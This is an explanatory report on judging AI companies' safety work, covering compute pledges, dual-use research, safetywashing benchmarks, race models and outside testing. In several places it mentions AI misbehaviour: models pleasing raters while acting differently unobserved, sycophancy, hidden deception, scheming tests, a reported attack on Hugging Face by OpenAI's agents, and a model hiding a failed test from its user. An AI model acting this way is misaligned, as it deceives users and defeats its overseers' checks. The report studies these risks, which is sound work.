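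Accounts differ on how much computing power the superalignment team received. A commenter discussing Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch had heard OpenAI employees on other teams complain that it had too much. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to getting the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have received much less than OpenAI promised and still have had more than some colleagues thought it deserved.

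Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its pledge because it had not explained how it would calculate the 20%. A better pledge would state what share of all research computing goes to safety each quarter, define safety research, and let an auditor see the records. Even then, more computing power would not always mean better research. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models, so a good project may need few chips. If the definition of safety research included all training with human feedback, the company could meet much of its target by training its next commercial chatbot.

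### Learning from human feedback

Dual-use research here means research whose results serve both safety and capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed for modern AI systems in 2017. It works as follows:

1. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices.
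3. They train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The safety purpose of training a model on human preferences is to teach it aims that most people can recognise but nobody can write down precisely, such as giving considerate replies. This training also directly makes the model more capable, because people prefer answers that are correct, complete and relevant. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

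In January 2023, Christiano defended the research, arguing that safety researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study its failures and develop better methods. He also thought the research had sped up AI progress only a little, because companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. If researchers had held the method back, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more sudden once somebody used it.

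His critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with the method. The chatbot had come out two months earlier and was already drawing money and competitors into the industry. Some also argued that the method hides problems, because a model learns to give answers that people approve of, whatever it would do when nobody is checking. Research cited by Strauss and colleagues offers some evidence for a version of this worry. It found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

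The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have built something like ChatGPT within a few months, the safety researchers gained experience and lost little time to prepare, but they lost much more if it would have taken several years. We can't test directly which would have happened. The GPT-3 comparison shows that the method made models much more useful, but not how much of that gain could have come from imitation.

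### Interpretability

Researchers can read every number inside an AI model without knowing what the numbers mean. Interpretability research tries to translate them into concepts that people understand. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found patterns in a medium-sized Claude model that corresponded to concepts such as deception, power-seeking and unsafe code. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed the model's behaviour. A developer might eventually use this method to detect a model that is hiding its intentions, although the researchers said it still had important limitations.

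The same understanding can help engineers build a better model. If researchers discover which internal mechanism lets a model recall something from earlier in a text, engineers can look for another that does the same thing but needs less computing power. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which Michael Poli and others used tests of recall drawn from interpretability research to help design a new type of language model. At the sizes they tested, the new model matched the standard design's performance with about 20% less computing power in training.

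Interpretability research usually has a longer path to capability gains than research on human feedback. Someone has to notice that a finding is useful for design, build the new system, and show that it still works at a large scale. Many findings never get that far. A rater could reasonably treat interpretability research as less likely to speed up AI progress, while checking whether the company's model-building teams use it.

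### Automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does safety research. OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build one about as good as a human researcher and then run many copies. The plan was attractive because safety work could then speed up along with AI, instead of depending on a few hundred specialists.

The team's best-known experiment shows what such a system might work on. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To imitate this, the team had a weak model, about as good as GPT-2, label examples for training the much stronger GPT-4. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's score with perfect labels this training closed. If the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model scores 80% with perfect labels and 75% with the weak model's labels, the training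 has closed (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. With the best training method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

An automated researcher could try hundreds of training methods and keep the ones that close most of the gap. To do that, it would have to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. A company could then turn the same system into a capabilities researcher, without any further discovery, by giving it a different target, such as a higher score in mathematics.

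Supporters can reply that companies will automate capabilities research anyway, so safety research must keep up. But capabilities research is often easier to score. For example, it is much easier to check a mathematics answer than to tell whether a model would behave well in an untested situation. Automation may therefore help capabilities research more, even at a company that built the system for safety. A rater would need to know how much of the system's time the company devotes to safety.

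### The safetywashing test

Safetywashing means presenting capability gains or ordinary product work as progress on safety. It is easy to do if more capable models automatically score higher on a safety test, because a company can train a larger model and report the higher score as a safety improvement without having done any safety research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to find the tests that allow this. They took many models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of zero and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differed most. That sum is a model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the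 26 chat models in the study.

They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models and only two capability benchmarks. With two benchmarks that rise together, the method weights them equally.

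| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | −2.0 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.7 | 45 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.4 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.1 | 60 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 2.0 | 70 | 60 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only because B and C swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to attacks, S is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but it could not rely on that to raise its score for resistance to attacks.

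Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates that strongly with capability is no more distinct from it than those benchmarks are from each other. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
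| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions; also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
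| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the temptation to repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

More capable models scored higher on the ETHICS benchmark, which tests whether they recognise moral norms, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company that reports only its ETHICS score could therefore appear to be making progress while its models become more sycophantic.

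A similar problem affects BBQ, which has two sets of questions. In one set the facts are unclear, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. In the other, the text gives the answer, and scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The designers included the second set only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported its scores as a safety result.

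In 2025, several of the same researchers released MASK, which tries to separate honesty from knowledge better by asking a model what it believes and then giving it a reason to say something else. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. This result is more useful than a TruthfulQA score, which mixes the two.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

Safety research can still be worthwhile when its test correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas a safety project usually tries to improve a particular one. Suppose researchers train model D to admit when it is unsure, and its truthfulness score rises from 60 to 75 while its knowledge and mathematics scores stay the same. They have made the model safer, even though scores on the truthfulness test have a 90% correlation with capability.

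The Brier score compares a model's stated confidence with whether it was right. Ren and colleagues found that across models it is almost the same as accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, but they accept that it may be a good way to compare methods on a single model. A rater should therefore be suspicious of a company that uses it to compares its new model with last year's, and less suspicious of one that compares the same model with and without the safety method.

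If safety is strongly linked with capability because more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, the public benefits whether or not the research is called safety research. But the company cannot fairly claim credit for doing more safety work than it would have done anyway to improve its product.

A low correlation with capability does not make a test useful. For example, the share of a model's answers that begin with a vowel probably has little to do with capability, but it also has nothing to do with safety. Ren and colleagues say that the low correlations they found for bias tests do not show that those tests are good. A badly designed test can have a low correlation simply because its results are mostly noise.

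The relationship may also not hold among today's strongest models. The smallest models in the study had half a billion parameters, and the best were the leading open models of early 2024. A rater would need to repeat the calculation with current models before relying on the relationship.

### The dispute over what counts as safety research

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, he gave companies credit for publishing alignment research and wrote that most developers near the frontier published almost none. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, objected in the comments. He said Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment research, some of them similar to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. Hendrycks considered Meta's papers general capabilities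 research, but he thought a rater who credited Anthropic's work had to explain why Meta's did not count.

Hendrycks suspected that the answer depended more on who wrote a paper than on its content. Many safety researchers at the leading companies have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. He argued that a paper should not count as alignment research just because its authors belong to that community or its title contains the word "alignment".

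Hendrycks also criticised the scorecard for giving companies credit for having staff who work on scalable oversight, which is research into ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The scorecard did not require companies to use the results on their main models, and he thought they could easily present capabilities research as scalable oversight. The figures for QuALITY and GPQA, two tests that researchers in that field have used, later gave some support to his view. They do not show that the whole field is mislabelled, since a method for supervising advanced models could be valuable even if the available tests measure it badly.

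Stein-Perlman welcomed the feedback but disagreed with some of its factual claims. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that criteria should ideally leave little room for personal judgement, which is hard to achieve when rating safety research. Anyone can check whether a company has published a paper on alignment, but a criterion based on that check would credit any paper described as alignment research. Deciding whether the paper reduces a serious risk requires expertise, and experts disagree.

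Strauss and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that companies define safety too narrowly. Only 4% of the corporate papers in their study dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. No paper from companies or universities covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families were already suing over such harms. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with speculative catastrophes. Someone who thinks those catastrophes are likely would reject the criticism about preoccupation but might still accept the one about commercial incentives.

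The field has also changed since some of these counts were made. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that papers on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, although there were few safety papers in 2020. The share on robustness, defences, limiting capabilities and identifying threats rose from 18% to 60%. A rater who used a list of topics from 2020 would miss much of the safety research companies now do.

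### What to record about each project

A rater could avoid part of this dispute by describing each project instead of deciding whether it counts as safety research. Three entries would cover most of what matters: the risk the project addresses, the capability the company gains, and whether rivals can use the safety result. The entries for the examples above might look like this.

| Project | Risk addressed | Capability gained | Can rivals use the safety result? |
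|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Models that follow badly specified aims | Large: the method makes chatbots much more helpful | Yes, the method is public |
| Finding concepts inside a Claude model | Hidden deception and other dangerous tendencies | Indirect: better understanding may lead to better designs | Yes, if they can see inside their own models |
| Training GPT-4 with a weaker model's labels | Losing the ability to supervise advanced models | Possibly large: success means a better-performing model | Yes, OpenAI published the method |

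The entry for the risk should be specific enough to check. For example, "reduces how often the model hides a failed test from its user" is better than "makes AI more trustworthy".

Capability gains are easier to estimate if the company tests the same model with and without the new method. Suppose that, across earlier models, each extra 10 points on a capability test went with 6 more points on a safety test, and that a new method raises capability by 5 points and safety by 10. The capability gain alone would predict a safety gain of 3 points, so the method deserves credit for the other 7. Ren and colleagues call this differential safety progress. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out any discovery that makes a later model more capable.

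Publication alone doesn't determine whether rivals can use a result. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may keep robustness research unpublished because attackers could learn from it. A company that shares such work privately with other developers deserves credit, as it does for privately sharing dangerous test details. Even a published method may be of little use to rivals if it depends on data or software that only one company has.

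The earlier dilemma over publishing cheaper training methods becomes harder when a method also improves safety. Suppose the hypothetical company Tarn finds one that halves the rate at which its models deceive users and cuts training costs by a third. Publishing it would make rivals' models more honest but also help them train larger ones. Tarn may be able to publish the part that reduces deception and withhold the part that saves money. If it can't separate them, the rater should record both effects.

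## How should a firm be judged if it does safety work and also builds the most capable systems?

Whole companies also face Tarn's dilemma over publishing one method. Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index and builds some of the world's most capable AI models. Its leaders argue that a company has to build such models to make AI safer. Critics argue that building them speeds up a dangerous race and that safety research does not make up for this. Most ratings cover how carefully a company builds AI, but not whether it should build it at all.

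### The case for building at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also have to learn how a method's results change as models grow, because the models they worry about most do not exist yet. And if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous, somebody will need strong evidence of this, which Anthropic expected only large models to provide.

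A university could pay to send questions to a company's model. Anthropic considered that inadequate, because researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or retrain it need to develop it themselves.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research at the frontier could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It tried to limit this by generally not publishing its capabilities research. It also delayed the release of the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research, until the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed.

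Amodei's recent essays put more weight on Anthropic's influence over other developers. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, by starting a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, and they may have to copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

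The remaining argument is that less careful developers would take a careful company's place. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, described the same worry among safety researchers he knows at AI companies. He wrote that they feel trapped because if their companies stop, less conscientious ones will replace them, and if they continue, they may help to cause enormous harm.

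### The case against

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it induces its rivals to race too. Anthropic may also lead them to adopt better safety practices, but he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor bargain. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less strongly.

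Some critics say Anthropic originally planned to stay behind the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can hardly check what people understood from private conversations, but the 2023 essay shows that Anthropic once treated its distance from the public frontier as a reason to hold a model back.

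A successful company also attracts money and talent to the field. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Part of that money would probably have gone to other AI companies if Anthropic did not exist, so Anthropic added only the rest to the field.

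Amodei's story about recruits likewise supports his critics about as well as it supports him. Some of the engineers who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices would otherwise have worked for a rival, but others might have refused to build frontier AI at all if no company had seemed respectable enough to join. Nobody has published an estimate of how large each group is.

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the essay did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. Those reasons have grown since Anthropic sold shares to the public. Before the sale, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

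### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

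Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A team's capability can be anything from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

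Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But a disaster also becomes more likely if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing its own safety level. (If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.) If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

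This table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities increases the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, since it will probably lose the race anyway. When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead of the second-place team, but it has to cut corners if its lead is small.

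More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risk and are less likely to win against more competitors. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. It is usually safer for each team to know only its own capability, but when μ and e are both low, it can be safer for all teams to know all capabilities.

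The model mostly supports the critics, since a new company adds another team. But all the teams in it have the same priorities, so it can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that adding a careful company is different from adding a careless one. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents.

### Why careful companies may still cut corners

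Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked for ways out of such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company may gain by spending less on safety even though all would be better off if everyone spent more. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, all stood to gain from cooperation, and would all suffer if it failed. They also thought cooperation was more likely if a company lost little by being careful alone and gained little by cheating when others were careful.

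In November 2026, OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It proposed shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

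On this view, a rater should ask how careful a frontier company is and what it does to make cooperation easier. Letting outsiders verify its precautions should help, because a company that knows its rivals are careful has less reason to cut corners. Publishing information about capabilities may have the opposite effect. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would help governments decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

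### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company is certain to build the first very powerful AI, and that its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then enters the race. It has a 20% chance of being first, and its AI would have only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%.

Entry reduces the risk by 1.6 percentage points if neither company changes its behaviour. But the first company now has a competitor and may shorten its tests, and the newcomer may shorten its own to keep up. If competition raises the risk from both companies by one percentage point, the total is 9.4%, and entry is still worthwhile. If it raises both by two points, the total is 10.4%, and the careful company's entry has increased the risk.

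More generally, a newcomer's entry reduces the risk only if competition adds less than p × (R − r), where p is the newcomer's chance of being first, R is the original company's risk and r is the newcomer's risk. The table shows this limit, in percentage points, when R is 10%.

| Newcomer's chance of being first | Newcomer's risk is 2% | Newcomer's risk is 5% | Newcomer's risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
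| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A newcomer that is only slightly safer than its rival does harm if it makes the race even a little more dangerous. Founders are poor judges of how much safer they are. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop advanced AI safely, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. Each group expected to be more careful than its rival, and at least some of these founders must have overestimated the difference they would make.

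The calculation also assumes that the newcomer takes its 20% chance from the most dangerous company. Suppose instead that two companies were already in the race, with risks of 10% and 3%, and the newcomer takes its whole chance from the safer one. The total risk falls by only 0.2 × (3% − 2%), or 0.2 percentage points. Customers who care about safety might easily produce this result, because Anthropic would be more likely to draw them from a careful company than from a careless one.

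The newcomer's influence could matter more than who finishes first. If its example leads the original company to adopt better safeguards, and that company's risk falls from 10% to 7%, the total risk is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 2%, or 6%. Competition would have to add more than four percentage points of risk to outweigh the benefit. This fits Amodei's account of the race to the top, which he says does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

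Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well below 1% to above 50%, so no one could detect a change of 1.6 points. A rater can still look for evidence about the direction of the effects, such as whether rivals copy the company's safeguards or shorten their tests when it releases a model. Events in 2026 provide some evidence of this kind.

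### AI that does AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development Claude does. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Claude led about 26% of this work, up from almost none in February. "Led" means Claude could carry out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, with people supervising. Anthropic said no part of the work was fully autonomous. It had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering. It had recently devoted about 6% of its research and development computing power to safety.

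The 26% comes partly from a version of Claude, which rated the work using a scoring system developed by an outside AI company. People then checked the results. The rise since February is probably too large to come only from rating errors, but outsiders can't easily check the exact figure or compare it with other companies.

The share of computing power spent on safety is useful to a rater because companies rarely publish it. A low share does not prove neglect, but Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier partly by its safety research, so a critic could reasonably ask it to explain why 6% of the computing power is enough.

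AI-driven research makes being ahead more important, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Treating AI development as a race with a single winner is therefore more realistic than it was in 2013. AI-driven research also gives everyone outside the company less time to respond. If AI doubles the speed of research, a safety team that uses AI may be able to run twice as many experiments, but legislators will not pass laws twice as fast.

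Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models, which is meant to limit this effect, may not limit it much. If the company produces a more advanced model every 120 days, for example, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%. Amodei proposed longer waits for the industry, but Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that none of Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

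### Does safety research still need stronger models?

Amodei argued in September that pausing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

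If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study. The argument about access then justifies keeping today's models for research, but it is a much weaker reason to build stronger ones. Anthropic could reply that the next models will have dangers that today's lack. But a company could say the same at any level of capability, so this reply doesn't help a company know when to stop.

Outsiders may also have less need to build their own models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models similar to the access employees have. But Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Researchers can also lose access that depends on an invitation, so Anthropic's 2023 argument for having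 one's own model still has some force.

### The calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

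His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, perhaps with exemptions from competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. This is some of the best evidence for the race to the top, because a rival publicly matched a specific commitment. But OpenAI had its own reasons after the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been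 a primary topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks, so OpenAI may have been ready to act anyway.

The more demanding steps received less support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

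Governments were more hostile. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

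Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after September, and defended this by saying they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced that it was delaying training of its next model. So far, Anthropic seems able to get its main rival to copy a particular safety practice, but there is little evidence that it can get the industry to slow down.

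Lobbying is another test of Anthropic's influence, and the company has more control over it. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies advance, and promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, objected that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

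Bullock predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong laws, but said he would start to see it as "a basically good actor again" if it put significant resources behind them. Raters can check this by comparing the bills Anthropic supports in the new Congress with the law that Amodei described.

Some critics think even that law would be inadequate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that regulators cannot reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerous work with the government's endorsement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Someone who agrees with these critics would give a company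 little credit for continuing development a little more slowly.

### Three ways to rate a frontier company

A rater could estimate the benefits of a company's safety work, subtract the harm it does by speeding up the race, and give one net score. This is closest to what a job-seeker wants to know, but the score would depend mostly on the rater's guess about how much risk competition adds. The careful company in the invented example gets a positive score if competition adds one percentage point of risk and a negative score if it adds two. A reader who saw only the total could not replace the rater's guess with her own.

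A stricter rater could refuse to credit safety work until the race slows. That would stop a company from using good research to excuse reckless competition. But it would also rate Anthropic and xAI the same, despite the gap between them in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and neither could earn a better mark by improving its tests. No company can slow the race alone, so each company's grade would depend on what its rivals did. Bullock's version is fairer, because his opinion of Anthropic depends on what it does with its own lobbying money.

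A public rating would do best to score a company's conduct separately from its decision to build. The conduct score would cover matters such as testing, safeguards and honesty. The building score would cover what the company adds to the race and what it does to restrain it. Readers could then weigh the two, and a business choosing between models might reasonably ignore the building score.

Separate scores also suit people who object to building dangerous technology even if someone worse would build it otherwise, because a net score treats the overall effect as decisive. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them, and he knows that a more enthusiastic chemist will take it if he refuses. Taking the job might lead to fewer weapons, but Williams thought that this did not settle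 whether George should do it.

An entry for Anthropic's decision to build might look like this.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does it avoid pushing the frontier forward? | It held Claude back in 2022, but has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier. |
| Does it support binding limits on itself? | Amodei has proposed some, but Bullock says that the one federal bill it supported did not contain them. |
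| Has it said what would make it stop? | Only in general terms. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find this out. |
| Does it disclose how much AI speeds up its research? | Yes, but the figures come from the company and partly from its own model. |
| Can outsiders study its newest models? | Partly, through the six METR researchers. |

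Some companies would rank differently on this second score. Mistral, which failed the 2026 index, might do better than Anthropic because it has done less to advance the most capable AI. Anthropic's supporters would object that Mistral has also done less to make AI safe, but the conduct scores would already reflect that difference.

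## What do outside tests, employees and incidents add to a company's own account?

Most of the evidence raters use comes from the companies. Outside testers, employees and people harmed by a model can sometimes confirm or contradict what a company says. How much they add depends on what they could see and whether they are free to talk about it.

### Who tests the models

External evaluation is the testing of a model by people outside the company that made it. Some testers work for governments, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others work for independent organisations such as METR, or for specialists in one danger, such as SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers.

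For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how this testing works, and five replied. The table combines answers from four of them with what those four had published.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | UK AISI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
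| Deepest access | A version without safety training or filters | Pre-release versions, with the model's reasoning visible | A version with the relevant filters off | A version without safety training or filters |
| Longest test | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Does the company pay? | It offers to, and some testers decline | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Finished before broad internal use? | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

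The fifth company, Z.ai, said it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's system card did not specify any.

Access matters because a test run with the usual filters on partly measures the filters. The public needs to know what the model can do without them, in case criminals later find a way around them. No company reported giving testers either of the two deepest kinds of access on the institute's list, which are retraining the model and reading or altering its internal workings.

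Outside testers sometimes decline to evaluate a model for their own reasons, so a missing test doesn't prove that the company kept them out. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of staff time and already working with OpenAI on a longer study. The tested model may also differ from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests, and had not mentioned them in the model card.

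### Who pays and who may publish

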